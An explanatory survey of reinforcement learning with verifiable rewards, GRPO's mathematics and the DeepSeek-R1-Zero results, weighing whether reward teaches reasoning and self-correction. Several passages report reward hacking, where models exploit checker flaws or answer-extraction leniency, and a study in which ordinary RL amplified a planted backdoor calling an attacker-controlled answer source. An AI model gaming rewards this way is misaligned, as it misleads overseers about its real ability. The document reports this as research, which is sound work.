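# Whether reward can reliably teach language models to reason and correct themselves

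## The claim and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of existing writing, then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. One method for this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has been a main way to build "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer.

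The best-known claim about the method comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The researchers trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a set response format, but gave it no examples of how to reason. Its accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check its work, reconsider it and change approach. The paper concludes that nobody has to teach a model how to solve a problem because, with the right incentives, "it autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

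Guo and colleagues qualify that sentence in the same paper. They think the method needs hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power. They also concede that for tasks such as writing, where reliable checks are hard to build, a model may find ways to score well without doing the task well. So the claim worth testing, though still a large one, covers only problems whose answers can be checked reliably.

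### The parts of the process

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this training reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so a base model has no built-in preference for a good answer over a bad one.

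A program generates an answer from a model by drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. This is called *sampling*, and it means a model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. At temperature zero, also called "greedy" decoding, the program always picks the most likely token.

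A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. The program samples this text token by token, like the rest of the output, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Writing out the reasoning can therefore help because later steps can use earlier results.

A *rollout* is one complete response, including its reasoning, sampled from the model during training. DeepSeek sampled 16 for each question. A *checker* (papers usually call it a verifier) then gives each rollout a number, the *reward*. For a mathematics question, the checker can compare the final answer with an answer key, and for a programming question, it can run the code against prepared tests. In the simplest version, the reasoning itself does not affect the reward. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) formalizes this by giving every token in a response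 the same reward, for example +1 if the response is correct and −1 if it is not. A false step in a solution that reaches the correct answer therefore gets the same reward as the sound steps.

### Demonstrations, preferences and checked answers

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or *RLVR*. Its reward was a fixed positive number if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The project used about 30,000 prompts. For mathematics problems, the checker extracted the model's answer and compared it with the known one. For prompts that constrained the response, a small program for each type of constraint tested whether the response met it.

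Two older methods rely on people where RLVR uses a checker. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used one after the other in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good responses, then trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. The researchers used those rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Its predictions served as the score for reinforcement learning. This approach worked well for following instructions. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

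With demonstrations, the model learns from text that a person wrote. Guo and colleagues deliberately skipped that stage, arguing that written solutions often leave out the reflection and verification that went into them, and that copying human patterns may keep a model from finding better ones. With preferences, the model learns from its own text, which is scored by a reward model that tries to predict what people would prefer. DeepSeek avoided such reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. With RLVR, the model still learns from its own text, but a rule determines the score. People still write the questions and the answer key.

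The idea predates its name. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a handful of worked examples. They had the model write reasoning for thousands of questions, discarded the reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, trained the original model on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the trained model scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger. The method only worked if the starting model was already capable of some useful reasoning. The model also learned nothing from questions it failed, so the researchers gave it the answers to those questions and asked for reasoning that led to them. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. It averaged 74% on that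 year's competition problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o, and OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". The announcement gave no training recipe, and OpenAI kept the raw chains of thought from users, so outsiders could do little to check that statement. A few months later, DeepSeek published a method and released its models, and much of the research since has built on that work.

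### Three things called self-improvement

Papers in this field use "self-improvement" and its relatives for at least three different things.

*Self-correction* is when a model finds and fixes a mistake within one answer, such as an error in an earlier line of a calculation. This does not change the model's parameters, so it may make the same mistake the next time someone asks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes "intrinsic" self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback, from revision with outside help, such as the results of running a program.

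*Learning from scored outputs* takes place over a whole training run and changes the model's parameters. STaR and RLVR are both examples. Guo and colleagues refer to this process as a model's "self-evolution", though the model produces only the attempts, while people supply the questions and the method for scoring them.

In *self-generated training*, the model writes its own questions or marks its own answers. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces the answer key with a majority vote over the model's own samples, and mentions others in which the model generates its own curriculum. If the majority is wrong, training on the vote reinforces the error.

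*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement more broadly, as an automated loop that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each round builds on the last. This definition allows an outside checker or even a teacher model. It is sensible for designing a training system but too broad for judging the DeepSeek claim, because an answer key supplies the information that a model correcting itself has to do without.

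The three don't always occur together. A model may improve over training simply by making fewer errors, without learning to correct them. Another may revise its work when prompted, without having been trained to do so. The DeepSeek result was interesting because learning from scored outputs seemed to produce self-correction as a by-product. A more ambitious step is for the model to learn how to reflect. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treated that as future work, since the reflection procedures of the time were still largely handcrafted.

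### Pass@1 and pass@k

Since sampling is random, "can the model solve this problem?" has no yes-or-no answer. Researchers report two numbers instead. *Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.02. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 0.13, so pass@100 is about 0.87. The same model therefore looks far more capable by pass@100 than by pass@1. For a whole test, researchers average each measure over the problems.

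Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the standard way of estimating pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Putting a measured success rate into the formula above underestimates pass@k on average. They instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and computed the chance that k samples chosen at random from the 200 would include at least one success: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

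Pass@k measures whether a model can produce a correct answer among k samples, but not whether it can recognise which one is correct. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the best of k samples chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. They drew 100 samples per problem from a further-trained version of Codex. Using the tests to choose a sample solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%.

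The gap between the two measures matters for judging training. If reward raises a problem's pass@1 from 0.02 to 0.60, the untrained model would probably have found the solution within a hundred draws, and training has made it common. Researchers dispute whether RLVR ever does more than this. A run of failures also does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. Xu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 128 draws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They evaluated one untrained model twice, with 128 draws per problem each time. Of the 25 competition problems it never solved in one evaluation, it solved 7 in the other, each with a single correct sample. In a comparison of models before and after training, such chance successes could be mistaken for new abilities.

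### What "reliably" would require

If reward reliably teaches reasoning, the effect should appear in different model families, on different kinds of task, and in repeated runs. The model should also learn the intended behaviour, not just something that resembles it.

The range of models is narrower than the number of papers suggests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 open reasoning models and their origins, and all of them descend from one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Success with all 21 would therefore be much stronger evidence about Qwen2.5 than about language models in general.

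Whether gains on one task spread to others is a separate question. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR raised the smaller model's score on grade-school mathematics, one of the skills it trained, from 84.3 to 87.6, while the average over the full set of tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 on the same mathematics test, where it had little room to improve. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly lower even on a new edition of a familiar exam, the 2025 version of a competition whose 2024 problems had become a standard benchmark.

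Repetition has to cover two sources of chance, the first of which is the evaluation. The 2024 competition set has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the small sets. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. In their re-evaluation, the gains claimed for several small models trained with reinforcement learning were within the normal variation of the model they started from. This finding is limited because the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and reinforcement learning worked better when applied directly to base models.

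The other source of chance is the training run, and the evidence on how much it matters is mixed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with three seeds each. Final accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion one. Xu and colleagues instead counted the individual problems lost and gained. For one method, the number lost per problem gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 depending on the training seed, so the method had a net gain with one seed and a net loss with another.

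Repeated runs cannot settle whether a model has learned the intended behaviour, because a behaviour that only resembles it can be just as repeatable. *Tulu 3* reports that a more forgiving program for locating the final answer in a response could raise mathematics scores by up to 10 points with the model unchanged. A model that learned only to put its answer where the checker expects it could gain some of those points without getting better at mathematics. Guo and colleagues point to a sudden rise in the word "wait" as a sign of new reasoning patterns, but a model can write "wait" and then recheck a correct solution without changing it, or recheck a wrong one and keep the error. Neither counts as self-correction, which requires the model to replace an actual mistake with something correct.

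## How a score on the final answer changes the reasoning before it

In RLVR, the checker scores a rollout only after its last token, yet the behaviour that made DeepSeek-R1-Zero interesting occurs in the middle of its responses. The training algorithm has to turn that single score into a small change in the probability of every token in the rollout. DeepSeek used *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. Many later algorithms are modified versions of GRPO.

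### From scores to advantages

For any token in a text, a program can compute the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction to change the model's parameters to make that token more likely to follow the words before it. Training multiplies this gradient by a number and takes a small step, which makes the token more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Wang and colleagues show that imitation and reinforcement learning both do this and differ largely in how they set the number. When a model copies demonstrations, the number is 1 for every token. In REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, it is the reward for the whole response.

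Using the raw reward works, but the updates are noisy. Subtracting a baseline, the model's average score, reduces the noise without changing the expected update. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the *advantage*. PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI and others used for training on human preferences, gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the second model because it is typically about as large as the first, and because accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn when only the last token receives a score. Its algorithm, GRPO, instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline.

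For each question, then, the program samples a group of G rollouts and the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Other results from the same group size give:

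| Correct out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation reinforces a lone success much more strongly than one of many. OLMo 3, a later open model, was trained without this division to avoid amplifying questions that were much too easy or too hard. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact numbers also depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G in that calculation would change +1.73 to +1.68.

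In the first and last rows of the table, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The scores then produce no update, even if the group contains hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning, some of it good. This happens often on hard questions. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, all 16 rollouts will be wrong in about 72% of groups, and at a success rate of 0.1%, in about 98%. Likewise, a model that succeeds 98% of the time will produce an all-correct group about 72% of the time. The model therefore learns from a question only while it answers correctly sometimes but not always. Wang and colleagues report that training for both OLMo 3 and Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, discarded groups with identical rewards, and that OLMo 3's training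 sampled replacements to keep its batches full.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

The remaining parts of GRPO limit how far the model moves. A training program may take several steps using one batch of rollouts, and after the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. GRPO tracks the difference with a ratio for each token:

ρ = π_θ(token | text before it) / π_old(token | text before it)

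Here π_old is the token's probability under the model that sampled the rollout, and π_θ is its probability under the model in training. For each token, the algorithm tries to maximize

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

It averages this quantity over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group. (Averaging within each rollout creates a length bias, which later variants correct.) The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a correct rollout gets no further push once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token in a wrong rollout gets none once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. If a token in a correct rollout has become less likely, it still gets pushed up, so clipping doesn't block corrections.

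Clipping matters more in some runs than in others. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* describes sampling 8,192 rollouts at a time and splitting them into 16 smaller batches, so the ratio can move away from 1. For the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the researchers set ε to 10, which is extremely loose. The limits become −9 and 11, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping stopped only increases of more than elevenfold. The researchers report that a lower ε could cut off the gradient for many tokens and make the model worse, while a higher one risked instability.

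D is the *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from a reference version of the model. GRPO estimates it for each token as

D = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

This is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive when they differ. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.25, D is about 0.31. The coefficient β sets how strongly such differences are penalized. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but only 0.001 for R1-Zero, whose training also replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty could slow the model's drift but could not keep it near where it started. OLMo 3 and Magistral were trained without the penalty. The model learns about right and wrong answers only through the advantage.

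### How checking can spread when nothing rewards it

None of these formulas has a term for checking. They make checking more common only if rollouts that contain a check score better than rollouts that don't. A simplified procedure, which is not GRPO itself, illustrates how quickly checking can become more common. In each round, the program samples many rollouts, keeps only the correct ones, and trains the language model until its new rollouts have the same mix of behaviours as the kept ones.

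Suppose that 10% of rollouts contain a check and that these succeed half the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 100 contain a check and 50 of those are correct. The other 900 yield 180 correct answers. The program keeps 230 rollouts, and 50 of them, or about 22%, contain a check. That is the share in the next round, and the process repeats:

| Rounds of training | Rollouts with a check | Correct answers |
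|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 22% | 27% |
| 2 | 41% | 32% |
| 3 | 63% | 39% |

Each round multiplies the odds of a check by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. By the third round, checking has gone from unusual to normal, even though nobody has defined a check or looked for one. By assumption, a check works no better at the end than at the start, so all of the gain in accuracy comes from the model checking more often. In real training the quality of the checks might also change, but a rising count of checks is not evidence that it has.

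The closest real methods are STaR, which also trained on successful reasoning, and a variant that *DeepSeekMath* calls online rejection sampling, in which the current model keeps supplying new rollouts. GRPO differs by also making wrong answers less likely. With the starting numbers above and a very large group, rollouts with a check would have an average advantage of about +0.64 and those without one about −0.07, so the share with a check would still rise. How fast it rises depends on the size of each step and the limits described earlier. When the DeepSeek researchers compared GRPO with online rejection sampling on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better. But the GRPO run also got its scores from a trained reward model, while the other run used a rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making wrong answers less likely.

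The first consequence of this arithmetic is that a behaviour the model never samples cannot spread, since multiplying zero by 2.5 gives zero. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines what the reward can evaluate. A behaviour that begins in one rollout out of 10,000 can spread, and with the same advantage as the checks it would reach half of all rollouts in about ten rounds. But R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per step, so a behaviour that rare would appear only about once in 20 steps, and that one rollout may fail for some other reason. Other changes in the model can also lead it to start sampling a behaviour later in training. Still, behaviours that are common at the start have a large lead, an effect that Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer". A rare strategy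 can overcome that lead if it works on many kinds of task, at least in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Second, a shortcut that scores well spreads in the same way. Suppose a trick always gets full marks, perhaps because the checker has a flaw, while honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. In the simplified model, the trick would go from 0.2% of rollouts to more than half in four rounds. Zhang (2026) produced a real case in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* by first training models to call an outside source of answers that an attacker controlled. Before reinforcement learning, the models called it at rates of only 0–0.2%. Since the source gave correct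 answers, calling it scored better than trying the problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training.

### One score for thousands of tokens

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of a long attempt deserve credit for its result. GRPO does little to solve it, since it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the example with 4 correct rollouts out of 16, a mistake in a correct rollout and the step that later fixes it would both get +1.73, while a sensible check in a failed rollout would get −0.58.

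The method can still work because the errors tend to average out. Sampling is random, so it resembles a randomized trial. If the model sometimes checks its work at a given point in a solution, and the continuations with a check succeed more often than those without, training makes checking more likely on average. When a choice of words has no effect on the result, the increases and decreases in its likelihood cancel out. Sixteen rollouts are far too few for this, particularly since they soon diverge and rarely pass through the same point. The averaging requires thousands of questions, and it helps only if the model treats similar situations alike, so that what it learns from one solution carries over to others.

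When only the final answer is scored, a rollout that makes a mistake and corrects it gets the same score as one that never made the mistake. Training therefore makes a mistake less common only to the extent that it lowers the chance of a correct answer. If the model corrects the mistake nearly every time, there is little pressure to stop making it, and there is no pressure against faulty steps that don't affect the answer. A rising score doesn't show that the model's reasoning is getting sounder, so that has to be measured separately. One remedy is to score the individual steps as well. A version of GRPO that did this outperformed the version with one score per rollout in tests on DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model.

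Models seem to learn something about individual steps even when they are trained on answers alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a reward based only on the final result to train models to judge solutions, then tested whether they had also become better at evaluating individual steps. They had, but the stability of the improvement depended on the starting model. The model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved rapidly at judging outcomes, but its step-level score got worse late in training. A model that had previously learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept improving at both.

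The score also carries very little information. A right-or-wrong result provides at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. For a question that the model solves 25% of the time, it provides about 0.81 bits, and at 2% about 0.14. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Their correctness scores together carried at most 5.3 million bits, roughly two-thirds of a megabyte. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that. By contrast, a written demonstration provides a target token at every position.

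Two-thirds of a megabyte is not much information for describing how to do mathematics, but it can be plenty for choosing among methods that the model already produces, because a score can favour a method without describing it. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found evidence consistent with this in the model's parameters. These parameters form large grids of numbers, which training could in principle change in very complicated ways. Keeping only the simplest component of the change (its "rank-1" part, which a single pair of number lists can describe) recovered over 99% of the improvement. This doesn't prove that reward adds nothing new, because a simple change can still have large effects.

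### When a score on the answer is enough

In theory, a learner often loses little by seeing only the final score. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that one can convert a fixed collection of attempts with only total scores into data with a reward at each step, though this adds some error. The error grows with concentrability, which measures how much more often a strategy would visit some situation than the collected attempts did. The attempts are therefore a poor basis for judging steps if they rarely reach the situations that a better strategy would.

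*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that gathers its own attempts. It finds that final scores are almost as good as step-by-step scores if one fixed mix of situations and actions adequately covers whatever any available strategy would encounter. But it also constructs a problem where a learner with only final scores needs exponentially more attempts than one with step-by-step scores as the problem's dimension grows.

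These results concern how much data a learner needs and leave open whether the gradual updates that train a language model would find the right reasoning. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied that question with a small puzzle. The model receives a jumbled list of arrows that form two separate chains, each with n points, and a starting point on one of them. It has to name the last point of that chain. It may write down other points first, but the reward depends only on whether it finishes at the correct end. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of network behind language models) with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this puzzle in one step. Writing intermediate points makes it solvable. The model can follow the arrows forward, or it can wander back and forth along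 the correct chain for a very long time before reaching the end, and both methods earn nearly full reward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training a simplified one-layer transformer on the final answer leads it to the direct method under two main conditions. The model must begin with a slight preference for stepping forward over stepping backward, and a fixed share of the training puzzles must start within a few steps of the end. Training time then grows only with the square of the chain length, and the learned method works from any starting point, including those farther from the end than any in training.

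Without the easy puzzles, the result reverses. If every training puzzle starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The proof shows that a clumsy model starting that far away will almost certainly jump to another part of the puzzle before it finishes, and after a jump it is equally likely to end on either chain. It therefore scores about 50% whether its individual steps get slightly better or slightly worse. A GRPO group must contain mixed scores for the model to learn from it. A group for such a puzzle would contain plenty of right and wrong answers, with advantages near +1 and −1, but on average the model would still learn almost nothing from it.

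Ran-Milo and colleagues then tried a similar idea on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had to find the value of a variable from a set of linked equations. The reward covered only the final answer and its format. When they trained the model solely on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of test problems at that difficulty. Training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%. A mixture that stopped at 10 reached 91.6%, although it included no problems as hard as those in the test. More training on the hard problems alone would probably not have closed the gap, since progress had already levelled off. A small Llama model showed the same pattern. Training only on very simple problems also failed to produce success on the hard ones. The experiments cover one type of problem and small models, and the theorems concern a much simpler network, so neither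 establishes what mix of questions a large model needs.

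## The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run and attempts to repeat it

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers put each question into a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part. The format reward, given for using these tags, had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer.

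The run took 10,400 steps and about 198 hours on 512 processors, at an estimated cost of $202,000, not counting the base model. R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised the score to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average for human entrants. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy at the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%.

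R1-Zero probably did not achieve its scores by memorising test questions. The researchers removed training text that matched the tests, although they concede that this filter misses paraphrases. Stronger evidence comes from a Chinese olympiad whose 2024 problems appeared after July 2024, when the base model's training text ends. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on them, while DeepSeek-V3, which the company trained more conventionally from the same base model, scored 43.2%.

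### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek uses the phrase "aha moment" for two observations. One is a single response from partway through training. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice and correctly reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here". It wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem step by step, then went back to squaring both sides of the original equation. DeepSeek's printed transcript stops before any final answer.

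Rechecking makes sense on this problem because squaring can introduce false solutions, and only one root of that last equation, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, also satisfies the original. But in the printed lines the model repeats steps that were already right, so readers can see that it started over but not whether this led to a correction.

The researchers also tracked word counts over the whole run. Three people drew up a list of ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the researchers counted them at different points in training. The total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These counts are weak evidence of self-correction, since a model can write "wait" without fixing anything. Responses also became much longer during training, and longer text contains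 more of almost every word, particularly "but" and "however", which are both on the list.

The spike in "wait" is also hard to interpret because it came at almost the same time as a change in the training setup. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and response length both jumped, and the researchers attribute the jump to this change. Under the old limit, a rollout that was still reasoning at token 32,768 was cut off before it reached an answer, so it could not earn the reward for a correct one. The new limit allowed some of these longer rollouts to finish and be rewarded. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that longer thinking was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". Responses were already getting longer before step 8,200, so the new limit does not explain the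 whole trend, but a single run cannot show whether it contributed to the spike in "wait".

### What the model had read, and DeepSeek's other runs

DeepSeek used no demonstrations to train R1-Zero from its base model, but the base model's own training text did include some. *DeepSeek-R1* reports in an appendix that this text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers also infer, from the amount of mathematics and code in the text, that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They think this exposure is why it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

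The base model's training text probably contained little or no output from models like o1, which OpenAI announced two months after the text ends. DeepSeek also tested this concern by training Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, before o1, for about 10,000 steps. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while the version that Alibaba trained to follow instructions scored 7.9% and 4.6%. So the method can work on a model that has never seen another reasoning model's output. The test does not measure the effect of the worked solutions, corrections and second thoughts that people have posted online for decades, which both base models could have learned from.

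The R1-Zero result comes from one run on one model, and DeepSeek's attempts with other models had mixed results. Early runs with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion one brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models' responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Larger models improved. The researchers concluded that the method needs a sufficiently capable base model, though the success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that size is not the only factor. Qwen2.5-32B gained less from reinforcement learning than from *distillation*, which means training a model on text written by a stronger one, in this case R1. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after distillation.

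### Turning R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero was not a usable product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions such as format requirements, it scored 46.6%, which was lower than its own base model's 58.6%. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages, starting again from the base model:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | IF-Eval | Codeforces rating (programming contests) |
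|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 1444 |
| After cold-start examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 1534 |
| After first reinforcement learning stage | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 1687 |
| After second supervised stage | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 1746 |
| R1 (after final reinforcement learning stage) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 2029 |

The first stage trained the base model on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of good reasoning. To make them, the researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The researchers used the first person because users found it more engaging, and deliberately included reflection and verification. Training on these examples made the model better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by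 19 points.

Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the lost performance. This stage added a *language-consistency reward*, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. DeepSeek had to reward this separately because a reward for correct answers doesn't favor staying in one language. The researchers tested the language reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model mixed languages steadily more during training without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores held up under the reward, while coding scores fell slightly.

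For the second supervised stage, the researchers sampled many solutions from the improved model, kept the correct ones, and filtered out those with mixed languages or long paragraphs. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation. They then went back to the base model and trained it on the whole set. The last stage was reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general questions. The researchers used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

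R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and about nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. The extra stages mainly improved programming, instruction following and readability. They also make R1 poor evidence that reflection appears by itself. The researchers warn that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", and Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) caution in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that its human-like style may come largely from selected and edited examples. Only R1-Zero tests whether reward can produce such behaviour without those examples.

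### Whether the rechecking fixes mistakes

R1 has nevertheless become the usual subject for studies of checking, because anyone can read its chain of thought. Marjanović and colleagues found that it typically works out an answer and then reconsiders it several times, often going over the same ground. They call this "rumination", and more of it does not obviously improve the answer. One problem asked how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to be together. R1 quickly got the correct answer, 720. It then tried another method that gave 240, spent many cycles comparing the two, and had arrived at 480 by the twentieth cycle.

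In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined what R1 does after it reaches its first answer to a mathematics problem. In their sample, R1's further checking turned only five wrong answers into right ones, and all five changes were to formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. These counts exclude mistakes that a model fixes before it states a first answer, so they don't show that R1 never corrects itself. The researchers also took 62 wrong answers that the two models had failed to fix, and prompted the models to explain what had gone wrong and change strategy. This fixed 43 of them. Because the researchers used only answers they knew were wrong, the test doesn't show whether the prompt would also make a model abandon right answers. A newer model, MiniMax-M2,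 monitored its own work more effectively.

In a larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They collected over a million responses throughout training and used GPT-4o to mark those in which the model changed its approach partway through. Only about 6% of responses contained such shifts, and the shifts did not become more common or more useful as training went on.

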